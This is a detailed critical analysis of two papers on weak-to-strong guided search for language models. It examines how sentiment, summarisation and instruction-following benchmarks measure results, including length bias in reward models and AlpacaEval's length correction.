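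The final ranking gives some protection because it compares finished responses, for which the log-ratio no longer has to predict what comes next. However, it considers only the children of the M penultimate nodes with the highest R, so a prefix with an inflated score can displace the parent of a better response. It also uses the same guide pair as the search, so it lacks the separate check that TreeBoN gets from its reward model. In the ablation, maxima still beat averages in all four settings, so the benefit of preserving good paths outweighed the harm from overrated ones there. That could change with a less accurate guide or a longer search, since both make extreme errors more likely.

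## What sentiment and summarisation tests measure

Zhou et al. and Ding et al. first test their searches on continuing film reviews in a positive tone and summarising Reddit posts. Both grade the results with a gold reward, an automatic score that stands in for human judgement. They also use this reward to generate the preferences on which they tune the guide, so the experiment's target is fully specified.

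### A test with a known target

The design has four steps:

1. A gold reward model scores pairs of responses, and the researchers turn the scores into artificial preference labels.
2. They tune GPT-2 on these data. Supervised training teaches it the format, and DPO then teaches it the preferences. The models before and after DPO form the guide pair.
3. The guide pair steers a larger model on new prompts.
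4. The gold reward model scores the steered responses.

Zhou and colleagues draw each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so the preferences fit that formula, though real preferences may not. The search uses only the guide pair's approximation of the gold reward. If a steered model scores badly, either the small models learned the target poorly or the search failed to find good responses, since changing human tastes and careless annotators play no part in the test.

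The DPO paper used an earlier version of this design. For the sentiment test, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on film reviews from the IMDb dataset and labelled pairs of continuations with a sentiment classifier. They did 22 training runs with several methods, measured the classifier's reward and the KL divergence at regular intervals, and plotted one against the other. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO used the true classifier instead of a reward model learned from the labels. An inaccurate reward model therefore cannot explain all of PPO's shortfall. An experiment with human preferences could not have separated reward-model error from other causes as cleanly.

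Rafailov and colleagues had no true reward function for summaries. They trained on human comparisons from the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the results against summaries written by the original posters. At temperature 0, DPO won 61 percent of these comparisons and PPO won 57 percent. When asked only which summary was better, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers used a prompt that also asked which was more concise. In a separate check against PPO's best summaries, DPO won 58 percent of comparisons with human judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, it won 54 percent with the concise prompt but 47 percent with the simple one, so the choice of prompt changed which method came out ahead.

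Zhou and colleagues also make summarisation a controlled task. They fit a reward model, the gold model, to the human comparisons, then replace the original choices with labels based on its scores. Ding and colleagues do the same. Human judgement enters only when the researchers fit the gold model. If the gold model overrates long summaries, the guide learns to favour them, and the gold model then gives them high scores when it grades the results. The test can show how well a search transfers a small model's preferences to a large model's text, but it gives only indirect evidence about what readers would prefer.

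Both papers also report reward on sentiment and summarisation without KL divergence, which Rafailov and colleagues measured alongside it. The results therefore don't show how far each method moved from the base model to reach its score.

### Sentiment: what a high score rewards

In the sentiment test, the prompt is the opening of a film review, sometimes just a few words, and the base model continues it. The gold reward comes from a public classifier trained on IMDb reviews:

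gold reward = log P(positive) − log P(negative)

A score of 0 means the classifier gives the two labels equal probability. A score of 2 corresponds to an 88 percent probability of "positive", 4 to 98.2 percent and 5 to 99.3 percent. Both papers report a validation accuracy of about 93 percent, so the classifier is good at telling favourable from unfavourable reviews. It does not measure anything else, such as whether the review is informative or is about a film at all.

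Zhou and colleagues print scored continuations of the opening "While I don't consider myself":

| What the continuation contains | Base model and method | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation of a book by Lovecraft | gpt2-large, best-of-16 | 5.03 |
| Praise for the style of an unnamed show | gpt2-large, beam search | 5.19 |
| A comedy described as funny three times | gpt2-xl, emulated fine-tuning | 5.29 |
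| Two short statements that the film is lovable and entertaining | gpt2-xl, tuned directly with DPO | 5.52 |
| Doubts about a film from someone who has seen most of the series | Llama-2-7b, best-of-16 | −1.65 |

The first continuation isn't about a film, and the fourth contains almost no information, yet both score above 5. The last reads most like a considered review and scores by far the lowest. The prompt names no film, so a false statement about the plot would not lower the score. The scores can also depend on very few words. The unsteered gpt2-large sample has the same printed text as the best-of-16 sample but scores 1.96, so the three-point difference must come from the endings, which the paper cuts off.

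Average scores near the top of this scale are hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues report 4.35 for beam search and 4.50 for tree search on gpt2-xl. If every review scored close to its method's average, the classifier's probability of "positive" would rise only from 98.7 to 98.9 percent, a change no reader would notice. If instead successful reviews scored 5 and failures scored −3, 8.1 percent of reviews would be failures with beam search and 6.3 percent with tree search, a real but modest improvement. Reporting the share of reviews classified as negative would distinguish these cases.

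### Summaries: what people were asked

The human comparisons behind the summarisation test come from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team started with Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships, so the test covers a narrow kind of writing.

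Paid labellers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they understood from it. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Their instructions gave no formula for weighing qualities against each other, but listed six roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, concision and matching the post's style.

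An example from Stiennon and colleagues shows how difficult the trade-off between accuracy and coverage can be. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 is afraid that she will cry while shopping for a wedding dress and offend her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridesmaids. Summary A mentions the bridal party but describes doubts about whether to try on dresses that she never expresses. Summary B accurately describes her fear of crying but leaves out the rest. Four labellers chose A and three chose B, a disagreement that a reward model has to reduce to one score for each summary.

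Labellers agreed with one another on 72 percent of the training comparisons. The gold model that Zhou and colleagues fitted to these data predicts the human choice 73.6 percent of the time, and the one that Ding and colleagues fitted does so 72 percent of the time. The sentiment classifier reaches 93 percent, but the gold models are scored against single human labels, which are themselves unreliable. If each labeller independently picks the worse summary 17 percent of the time, two labellers agree 72 percent of the time. Under the same assumption, a model that matches 72 to 74 percent of the labels picks the better summary about 83 to 86 percent of the time, which makes the gold models roughly as reliable as one labeller.

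Agreement is probably lower for the summaries that a search produces. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement separately on pairs written by the same model. For their supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters, two labellers agreed 70.8 percent of the time, and the largest reward model agreed with a labeller 69.7 percent of the time. For the model already optimised on human feedback, these figures fell to 60.4 and 62.3 percent. When both summaries are good, as in comparisons between two search methods, the differences are smaller and more a matter of taste.

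### Can the gold model detect small differences?

Random errors largely cancel when scores are averaged over many summaries, as in Zhou and colleagues' evaluation on 1,000 prompts, but systematic errors remain however many prompts there are. An error rate per pair therefore does not directly give the error in a method's average. In Ding and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, tree search scores 2.19 and beam search 1.89, each varying by 0.03 or less across three random seeds, so the difference is unlikely to be luck in sampling. But if tree search produced summaries in a style that the gold model overrates by 0.3 points, every seed would show the same advantage.

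Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.3 corresponds to winning 57 percent of comparisons, and a lead of 0.1 to 52.5 percent, if the gold model is calibrated and the lead is the same on every prompt. A 57 percent win rate might be worth having, but a small systematic preference for something unrelated to quality could also produce it.

Length is the best-documented preference of this kind. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers tended to choose longer summaries, and the trained models "converged to the longest allowable length", according to OpenAI's own account of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. After a statistical adjustment for length, people's preference for the largest model's summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to around 65 percent, so length explained part of the model's advantage but not most of it.

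Reward models can exaggerate people's preference for longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then asked other people to compare each edited version with the original. When the edit made the summary longer, people and the largest reward model each preferred the edited version 89 percent of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76 percent of the time and the reward model only 63 to 66 percent, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The gold models in the two search papers are different networks, but they were trained on comparisons from the same project and could easily have picked up a similar bias.

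Using a language model as judge instead of a reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare four models' summaries of 200 articles, presenting each pair in both orders. The longer summary won about 74 percent of the decided comparisons, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of those extra words may have added useful content, so the figure doesn't measure bias alone. Still, a method could win many more comparisons with such judges by adding one sentence to each summary.

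The search papers report average rewards for summaries but not average lengths. Zhou and colleagues' printed samples, all for one post about a hesitant boyfriend, give mixed evidence on whether longer summaries explain the higher rewards. With Llama-2-7b, the unsteered summary has 31 words and scores 1.98, the best-of-16 summary has 44 words and scores 2.03, and the beam-search summary has 73 words, well over the original task's 48-token limit, and scores 2.80. With Llama-3-8B, the unsteered and beam-search summaries both have 44 words, but the score rises from 2.27 to 2.88. A few samples can't settle how much of the average gain comes from length, but a table of lengths would have helped considerably.

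### Are high-scoring summaries faithful?

A summary can also score well even if it adds details that are not in the post. The highest-scoring printed summary of the boyfriend post, at 3.04, comes from gpt2-xl with beam search and calls the boyfriend "very talented", which the post does not mention. In the separate accuracy ratings that Stiennon and colleagues collected, a summary with any unsupported detail, however small, could score at most 5 out of 7. The gold reward has no such limit. It also gives a higher score to a summary from a DPO-tuned Llama-2-7b that breaks off in mid-sentence and starts again (2.59) than to the unsteered model's readable summary (1.98).

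Reward models trained on whole-summary comparisons can still detect a serious factual error. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their largest reward model preferred the original about 97 percent of the time. An invented adjective is much harder to penalise, because labellers may overlook it or decide that better coverage outweighs it.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) supports scoring informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately. Human annotators and language-model judges rated summaries on each quality. Human-written summaries led on informativeness and faithfulness, but the judges rated several models level with or slightly above the human writers on coherence and conciseness. A single overall score can hide this pattern, because polish may make up for missing or unsupported content.

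Even a separate label for faithfulness may be too coarse. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that human labels for whole summaries do not reliably describe the individual sentences. To test automatic judges on single sentences, an annotator checked 492 sentences from 100 summaries against their source documents. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the dataset, while the least accurate, Llama-3.1-8B, disagreed on up to 29 percent. Checking each sentence with the better judge could have caught many of the invented details in steered summaries, though it would also have wrongly flagged some faithful sentences.

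Judges also tend to favour their own writing. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) finds that this tendency is stronger when the generated summaries share fewer word sequences with human-written ones. A steered model's summaries may well share few, so a judge from the same family as the base model would be a poor choice for this test.

### Zhou and colleagues' results

The table shows gold rewards averaged over three random seeds. The beam search keeps four prefixes, samples four continuations of each and uses chunks of five tokens. Beam search and best-of-16 rank candidates with the same GPT-2 pair.

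| Base model | Sentiment: unsteered | Sentiment: best-of-16 | Sentiment: beam search | Summaries: unsteered | Summaries: best-of-16 | Summaries: beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-large | 2.13 | 4.04 | 4.84 | −1.70 | −0.76 | 0.27 |
| gpt2-xl | 1.77 | 3.57 | 4.52 | −0.87 | −0.22 | 0.63 |
| Llama-2-7b | 1.86 | 3.12 | 4.05 | 0.65 | 1.08 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.92 | 3.16 | 4.20 | 1.14 | 1.46 | 2.01 |

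Beam search beats best-of-16 in all eight comparisons, by 0.80 to 1.04 points on sentiment and 0.53 to 1.03 on summaries. Emulated fine-tuning beats beam search on sentiment but not on summaries. The table omits emulated fine-tuning because the paper plots its scores without printing the values.

The sentiment task is a poor test of whether a weak model can improve a strong one, because the guide isn't weak at this task. Zhou and colleagues report that the tuned GPT-2 scores 4.6 on its own, higher than gpt2-xl and both Llama models score when steered. Someone who only wanted positive reviews could use the guide alone. The Llama models also gain less from the same guide. Best-of-16 adds 1.91 points on gpt2-large but only 1.26 on Llama-2-7b, although the two models start from similar scores. Either the GPT-2 pair ranks Llama's text less accurately or Llama's samples differ less from one another.

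Summarisation is a better test than sentiment. Zhou and colleagues report that, before any steering, every base model except gpt2-large summarises better than the tuned GPT-2. Beam search still adds 1.50 points on gpt2-xl, 0.96 on Llama-2-7b and 0.87 on Llama-3-8B. A model can apparently be used to pick the better of several summaries that it could not write itself, at least by the gold model's standard.

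### Ding and colleagues' results

Ding and colleagues add Qwen2.5-7B and three instruction-tuned models, and run beam search with the same settings as Zhou and colleagues. For tree search, they again report the best scores from several settings. All sentiment continuations have the same number of tokens, so length cannot affect their scores.

| Base model, sentiment | Unsteered | Best-of-16 | Beam search | Tree search |
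|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-large | 1.95 | 4.03 | 4.70 | 4.84 |
| gpt2-xl | 1.51 | 3.63 | 4.35 | 4.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.26 | 3.95 | 4.36 | 4.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.31 | 4.07 | 4.54 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-7b | 2.05 | 3.76 | 4.48 | 4.50 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 2.85 | 4.43 | 4.52 | 4.65 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.25 | 3.98 | 4.53 | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.67 | 4.19 | 4.45 | 4.74 |

| Base model, summaries | Unsteered | Best-of-16 | Beam search | Tree search |
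|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-large | −0.60 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| gpt2-xl | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Llama-2-7b | 1.20 | 1.86 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 2.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.39 | 2.26 | 2.42 | 2.46 |

On sentiment, the methods rank in the same order for every model. Tree search beats beam search by 0.02 to 0.43 points. The tuned GPT-2 scores 4.09 on its own, and all the steered models score higher with either search.

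The tuned GPT-2 scores only 0.12 on summaries, far below the unsteered Llama and Qwen models. Tree search still has the highest score for seven of the eight base models, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the exception. Its average lead over beam search is 0.33 points, but this falls to 0.17 when Llama-2-7b-chat is excluded.

### A guide that makes summaries worse

For Llama-2-7b-chat summaries, best-of-16 lowers the gold model's score from 2.14 to 1.81, and beam search lowers it to 1.33. If the guide ranked the 16 candidates at random, best-of-16 would score the same on average as a single sample, so the drop implies that the guide favours summaries the gold model scores low. A weak correlation would be enough. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of −0.19 between the guide's scores and the gold reward would produce best-of-16's drop of 0.33.

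Another possible cause is how the unsteered model generates text. Ding and colleagues call this "regular generation", and one of their tables for a different task labels the unsteered row "Greedy". If the 2.14 comes from greedy decoding, the two methods also differ in temperature, because best-of-16 samples at 0.7. Stiennon and colleagues found that very low temperatures gave the best summaries in their experiments, so the 16 samples could be worse than the greedy summary before the guide ranks them.

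This could explain the best-of-16 result, but it explains the beam search result less well. Beam search samples at the same temperature and applies the guide every five tokens, so a helpful guide should recover some of the lost reward. Instead, the score falls by another 0.48. More plausibly, the GPT-2 pair misjudges this model's summaries, especially unfinished ones. The pair learned from summaries in the style of Reddit users, and a chat model may phrase its answers differently.

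Best-of-16 scores below the unsteered baseline on Llama-2-7b-chat, which may conflict with Ding and colleagues' power-law assumption. Under that assumption, the weak pair ranks complete responses exactly as the strong model's ideal reward would. If that ideal reward is the gold reward, choosing the response the weak pair ranks highest among 16 samples can't lower the average score below that of a single sample. So for Llama-2-7b-chat, either the assumption fails or the unsteered baseline benefits from greedy decoding. Best-of-16 also falls below the unsteered score on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, by 0.13 and 0.14 points, and greedy decoding could more easily explain these gaps.

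Tree search raises the score to 2.78 with the same guide. This is surprising because, if the guide misranks the summaries, searching harder for the ones it ranks highest should lower the score. Ding and colleagues don't explain why the other two methods lower it.

One possible explanation is that tree search relies less on the guide. Its selection score includes the base model's probabilities, which seemed to help on Llama-3-8B summaries in the ablation and could keep the search close to what Llama-2-7b-chat would normally write. Choosing the best of several settings could also have helped, though probably not by 1.45 points. Comparing the guide's scores for the final summaries would test this explanation. If tree search's summaries have lower log-ratios than beam search's but higher gold rewards, the base model's probabilities are limiting the effect of a bad guide. If their log-ratios are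 higher, the guide ranks complete summaries better than the other two results indicate.

### Why the two sets of summary scores are not comparable

Both papers report gold rewards for summaries by gpt2-large, gpt2-xl, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8B, so it is tempting to put their tables side by side. The unsteered scores show why this doesn't work:

| Base model, unsteered summaries | Zhou and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Difference |
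|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-large | −1.70 | −0.60 | 1.10 |
| gpt2-xl | −0.87 | −0.08 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.65 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.14 | 1.57 | 0.43 |

Both papers score the same four frozen models without any search, yet every score is higher in the second paper. Each group trained its own gold model from Llama-2-7b, with different training settings, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues also put two example summaries before each post in the prompt, while Ding and colleagues give none. Ding and colleagues take their test posts from a separate TL;DR dataset to check that the method generalises.

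The difference between the columns shrinks from 1.10 to 0.43 as the models get stronger, so subtracting a constant from one column wouldn't make the scores comparable. Gains over the unsteered model aren't comparable either. Beam search with identical settings adds 0.87 points to Llama-3-8B's score in Zhou and colleagues' experiment but only 0.32 in Ding and colleagues'. Ding and colleagues' guide may be worse, their gold model may space the scores more closely, or their different prompts may leave less room for improvement. We can't tell from the published figures which of these explains the smaller gain.

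Sentiment scores are closer to comparable, since both groups use the same kind of public classifier and nearly the same prompt. But each group trained its own guide, and scores for the same method differ between the papers by about as much as scores for different methods differ within one paper. Ding and colleagues' tree search scores 4.84 on gpt2-large and 4.50 on gpt2-xl, while their beam search scores 4.70 and 4.35. Zhou and colleagues' earlier beam search scored 4.84 and 4.52, about the same as Ding and colleagues' tree search.

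## What instruction-following tests measure

Researchers who test instruction following rely on general-purpose graders because there is no agreed formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, whereas a classifier can define what counts as a positive film review. Zhou and colleagues have GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one of its own, while Ding and colleagues have two public reward models score each answer without comparing it to another. Both groups use existing models to guide the search, although for sentiment and summaries they trained a guide on the grader's labels.

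| | AlpacaEval 2.0, in Zhou and colleagues | OASST1, in Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 single-turn requests | requests from the OpenAssistant conversations |
| Comparison answer | GPT-4 Turbo's | none |
| Grader | GPT-4 Turbo | oasst-rm-2-pythia-6.9b and UltraRM-13b |
| Score | win rate, 0 to 100 percent | reward with an arbitrary zero |
| Length correction | yes | no |
| Guide pairs | a DPO-tuned model and its supervised version | an instruction-tuned model and its pretrained version |

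### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

AlpacaEval's prompts resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The judge compares two answers in random order and gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50 percent against itself.

This win rate depends heavily on the length of the answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose to 64.3 percent. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9 percent.

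Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(win) = σ(a + b · tanh(d / s) + c · g)

Here a is the model's overall lead over GPT-4 Turbo, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. b measures how strongly the judge's choices depend on length. The last term accounts for the prompt's difficulty g, and c measures how much difficulty affects this model's chances. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each further increase in length matters less.

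To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the length term and average σ(a + c · g) over the prompts. Suppose a = −0.5, b = 0.8 and the difficulty term is zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than GPT-4 Turbo's has a 53 percent chance of winning, because −0.5 + 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ 0.11. Without the length term, the chance is 38 percent. After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranges only from 41.9 percent when its answers are concise to 51.6 percent when they are detailed.

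Developers could exploit the correction by cutting their model's worst answers short, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Penalising large values of b reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 percent. The regression also doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may remove some real quality along with the bias.

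The corrected scores agree well with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The correction raised the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. But LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, reports a correlation of only 0.91 on 20 top models, compared with 0.94 for its own Arena-Hard benchmark. Ranking models of very different quality is easier than ranking similar ones, and a steered model is usually very similar to its unsteered version. A high correlation across the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that the test can distinguish between two decoding methods.

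### Search and best-of-N on AlpacaEval

Zhou and colleagues use two pairs of 7-billion-parameter guide models. One pair is Zephyr and its supervised version, and the other is the DPO-tuned and supervised versions of Tulu 2. The table shows length-controlled win rates. N is 16 for the two smaller Llama models and 4 for the rest, matching the number of chunks the search samples at each step.

| Base model | Unsteered | Zephyr: best-of-N | Zephyr: search | Tulu: best-of-N | Tulu: search |
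|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

The paper's abstract reports that search with the Zephyr pair raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4 to 37.9 percent and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from 16.0 to 20.1 percent. It omits the results for best-of-4, which uses the same guide only to choose among four complete answers. Best-of-4 reached 36.6 and 19.6 percent, achieving about three fifths of the first gain and almost nine tenths of the second. Across the five base models, search with the Zephyr pair adds 3.7 points on average and best-of-N adds 2.5. With the Tulu pair, search adds 3.5 points and best-of-N adds only 1.1.

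Zhou and colleagues' statement that best-of-N and emulated fine-tuning "mainly interpolate between weak and strong models" fits the results for emulated fine-tuning, but not those for best-of-N with the Zephyr pair. Emulated fine-tuning slightly lowered the scores of both Llama-2 chat models with the Zephyr pair and barely changed them with the Tulu pair. Best-of-N with the Zephyr pair improved all five base models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, reached 25.4 percent, above both its unsteered 22.9 percent and Zephyr's 13.2 percent.

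DPO raised Tulu's length-controlled win rate only from 9.0 to 9.5 percent, yet search guided by the Tulu pair gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct the highest score in the table. A guide's own win rate therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it steers another model.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, best-of-16 under the Tulu pair scores half a point below the unsteered model, while search scores 3.0 points above it. That drop is within sampling error, so the guide may still be slightly better than random at choosing complete answers. Scores from UltraRM, one of two reward models that Zhou and colleagues use as additional graders, support this. They average 2.68 for unsteered answers, 3.04 for best-of-16 and 3.43 for search. Either GPT-4 Turbo's judgments don't reflect what best-of-16 improved, or the improvement was too small to show in the win rate.

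Search beats best-of-N in all 40 comparisons, which cover every base model, both guide pairs and four measures: corrected win rate, raw win rate, and scores from two reward models, UltraRM and Starling. The comparisons aren't independent, because all four measures score the same answers, but their consistent direction is the best evidence in the paper that pruning helps with general requests. The paper's claim that search also beats every other method on every measure is not quite true. With the Tulu pair on Llama-2-70b-chat, emulated fine-tuning scores slightly higher than search on both reward models, although its win rate is lower, at 16.6 percent against 19.0.

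Comparing raw and length-corrected win rates suggests how much of the improvement comes from longer answers. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, search with the Zephyr pair adds 6.3 points to the raw win rate and 3.5 to the corrected one. With the Tulu pair, the gains are 7.6 and 4.7 points. Much of the raw improvement on this model seems to come from length. On the other Llama models, the raw and corrected gains with the Zephyr pair differ by well under a point. Scores from the two reward models are not corrected for length, so they can't be used to confirm that the remaining gain is due to better content.

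### Two reward models on OASST1

Ding and colleagues test three pretrained models, trained only to continue text, and five instruction-tuned ones. In the tables below, "OA" is the score from oasst-rm-2-pythia-6.9b, and "Ultra" is the score from UltraRM-13b. The OpenAssistant project trained the first of these reward models on OASST1. The first three rows are the pretrained models. The first guide pair is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and its pretrained version.

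| Base model, Llama guide | OA: unsteered | OA: best-of-N | OA: beam | OA: tree | Ultra: unsteered | Ultra: best-of-N | Ultra: beam | Ultra: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 1.33 | −3.05 | −1.13 | −2.21 | −1.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.68 | −1.28 | −0.56 | −0.10 | −9.15 | −10.40 | −9.53 | −7.56 |
| Llama-2-7b | −0.75 | −1.22 | −0.52 | −0.50 | −9.56 | −10.52 | −8.72 | −8.49 |
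| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.97 | −3.45 | −2.19 | −1.44 | −1.96 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 1.01 | −3.89 | −3.52 | −3.44 | −3.29 |
| Tulu-2-7b | −0.13 | 0.46 | −0.73 | 0.72 | −6.48 | −5.59 | −8.04 | −4.37 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7b | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.75 | −4.80 | −4.24 | −4.12 | −3.39 |

Tree search improves all eight models' scores with both graders and scores highest for six of them. Beam search scores highest with both graders for the other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are the strongest chat models in the table according to UltraRM, so the added complexity of tree search gave no advantage over beam search where the base model was already good.

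The second guide pair, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and its pretrained version, is half the size and gives weaker results.

| Base model, Qwen guide | OA: unsteered | OA: best-of-N | OA: beam | OA: tree | Ultra: unsteered | Ultra: best-of-N | Ultra: beam | Ultra: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.90 | −3.15 | −2.97 | −3.05 | −2.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.68 | −0.65 | −1.31 | −0.55 | −9.15 | −8.95 | −10.30 | −7.56 |
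| Llama-2-7b | −0.75 | −0.95 | −0.83 | −0.70 | −9.56 | −9.72 | −8.96 | −8.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.45 | 1.20 | 1.49 | 1.14 | 1.12 | −0.04 | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.74 | −3.45 | −3.37 | −3.38 | −3.28 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.44 | 0.73 | −4.29 | −4.24 | −6.88 | −3.81 |
| Tulu-2-7b | −0.13 | 0.36 | −1.28 | 0.46 | −6.48 | −5.88 | −9.94 | −5.35 |
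| Tulu-2-DPO-7b | 0.52 | 0.53 | −0.47 | 0.54 | −5.80 | −5.16 | −7.74 | −5.00 |

On the OASST1 reward model, the average gain from tree search falls from 0.35 with the Llama pair to 0.07 with the Qwen pair. When the Qwen pair guides the search, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 1.14, down from 1.45 unsteered, and Llama-2-7b-chat scores 0.73, down from 0.79. Ding and colleagues nevertheless conclude that tree search with the Qwen pair "consistently and robustly improved scores".

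The unsteered scores should not depend on the guide, yet six of the sixteen differ between the two tables. Three differ by 0.10, and the others by 0.40, 0.50 and 1.00. All six have the same second decimal in both tables, which suggests that typing errors are a more likely cause than repeated runs. The discrepancies affect one conclusion, because tree search with the Qwen pair gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an UltraRM score of 1.04, which is a small loss if the unsteered score is 1.12 and a gain if it is 0.62. The UltraRM score for tree search on Llama-3-8B is also −7.56 in both tables, although the guides differ.

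Beam search with the Qwen pair lowers both graders' scores for each of the three chat models derived from Llama 2, while best-of-N with the same guide raises them all. The guide apparently ranks finished answers from these models well but unfinished ones poorly. Zhou and colleagues also steered Llama-2-7b-chat, where beam search beat best-of-N with both guide pairs. The failure may therefore come from the Qwen pair or unsuitable search settings, and isn't a general weakness of beam search on this model.

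Ding and colleagues call UltraRM the more stringent grader and say that the advantages of tree search are clearer under it, but UltraRM also uses a wider scale. The two models in the Llama guide pair score 3.88 points apart on UltraRM and 1.46 apart on the OASST1 reward model. On both graders, tree search raises Llama-3-8B's score by about 40 percent of that gap. UltraRM's scores also shift with the prompts. Unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 2.68 in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues and −3.45 in those of Ding and colleagues.

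### Preferences or the habit of answering?

Zhou and colleagues always pair a preference-tuned model with its supervised version. Both models can already answer requests, so their log-ratio mostly reflects what preference tuning changed. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether a pretrained model could replace the supervised one. Ding and colleagues do pair tuned models with pretrained ones, so their log-ratios reflect everything the developers did after pretraining, including teaching the model to answer requests.

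Given the refund request, a pretrained model might continue the customer's complaint or turn the text into a forum thread. Suppose any real reply has a log-ratio 20 points higher than such a continuation, while a good reply is only 1 point higher than a poor one. Steering a pretrained model with this log-ratio mainly selects replies over continuations. A chat model's candidates are all replies, so the one-point difference determines which is selected. An improvement on a pretrained model may therefore have little to do with preferences.

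The scores suggest that the pretrained Llama models had much to gain from learning to answer. On UltraRM, Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7b score −9.15 and −9.56 unsteered, close to the −10.01 of the pretrained 1-billion-parameter model in the guide pair. Tree search with the Llama pair closes only part of the distance to their instruction-tuned versions:

| Pretrained model | Share of gap closed, OA | Share of gap closed, Ultra |
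|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39% | 28% |
| Llama-2-7b | 16% | 19% |

On its own, the tuned model in the guide pair scores 0.64 on the OASST1 reward model and −6.13 on UltraRM. Both steered Llama models score lower on both reward models, so a user would get better answers from the 1-billion-parameter guide alone, with far less computation. The same holds with the Qwen pair. Steering a pretrained model makes more sense for Qwen2.5-7B, which was already better than either guide.

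A simple transfer of the habit of answering doesn't explain everything, though. Best-of-N lowered the pretrained Llama models' scores from both graders, but it should have helped them considerably if the Llama pair reliably preferred replies to continuations. One possible reason is that the log-ratio is a sum over tokens and can keep growing as the text gets longer, so a rambling answer might score higher than a short, complete one. Greedy decoding may also have helped the unsteered model, as it may have on summaries.

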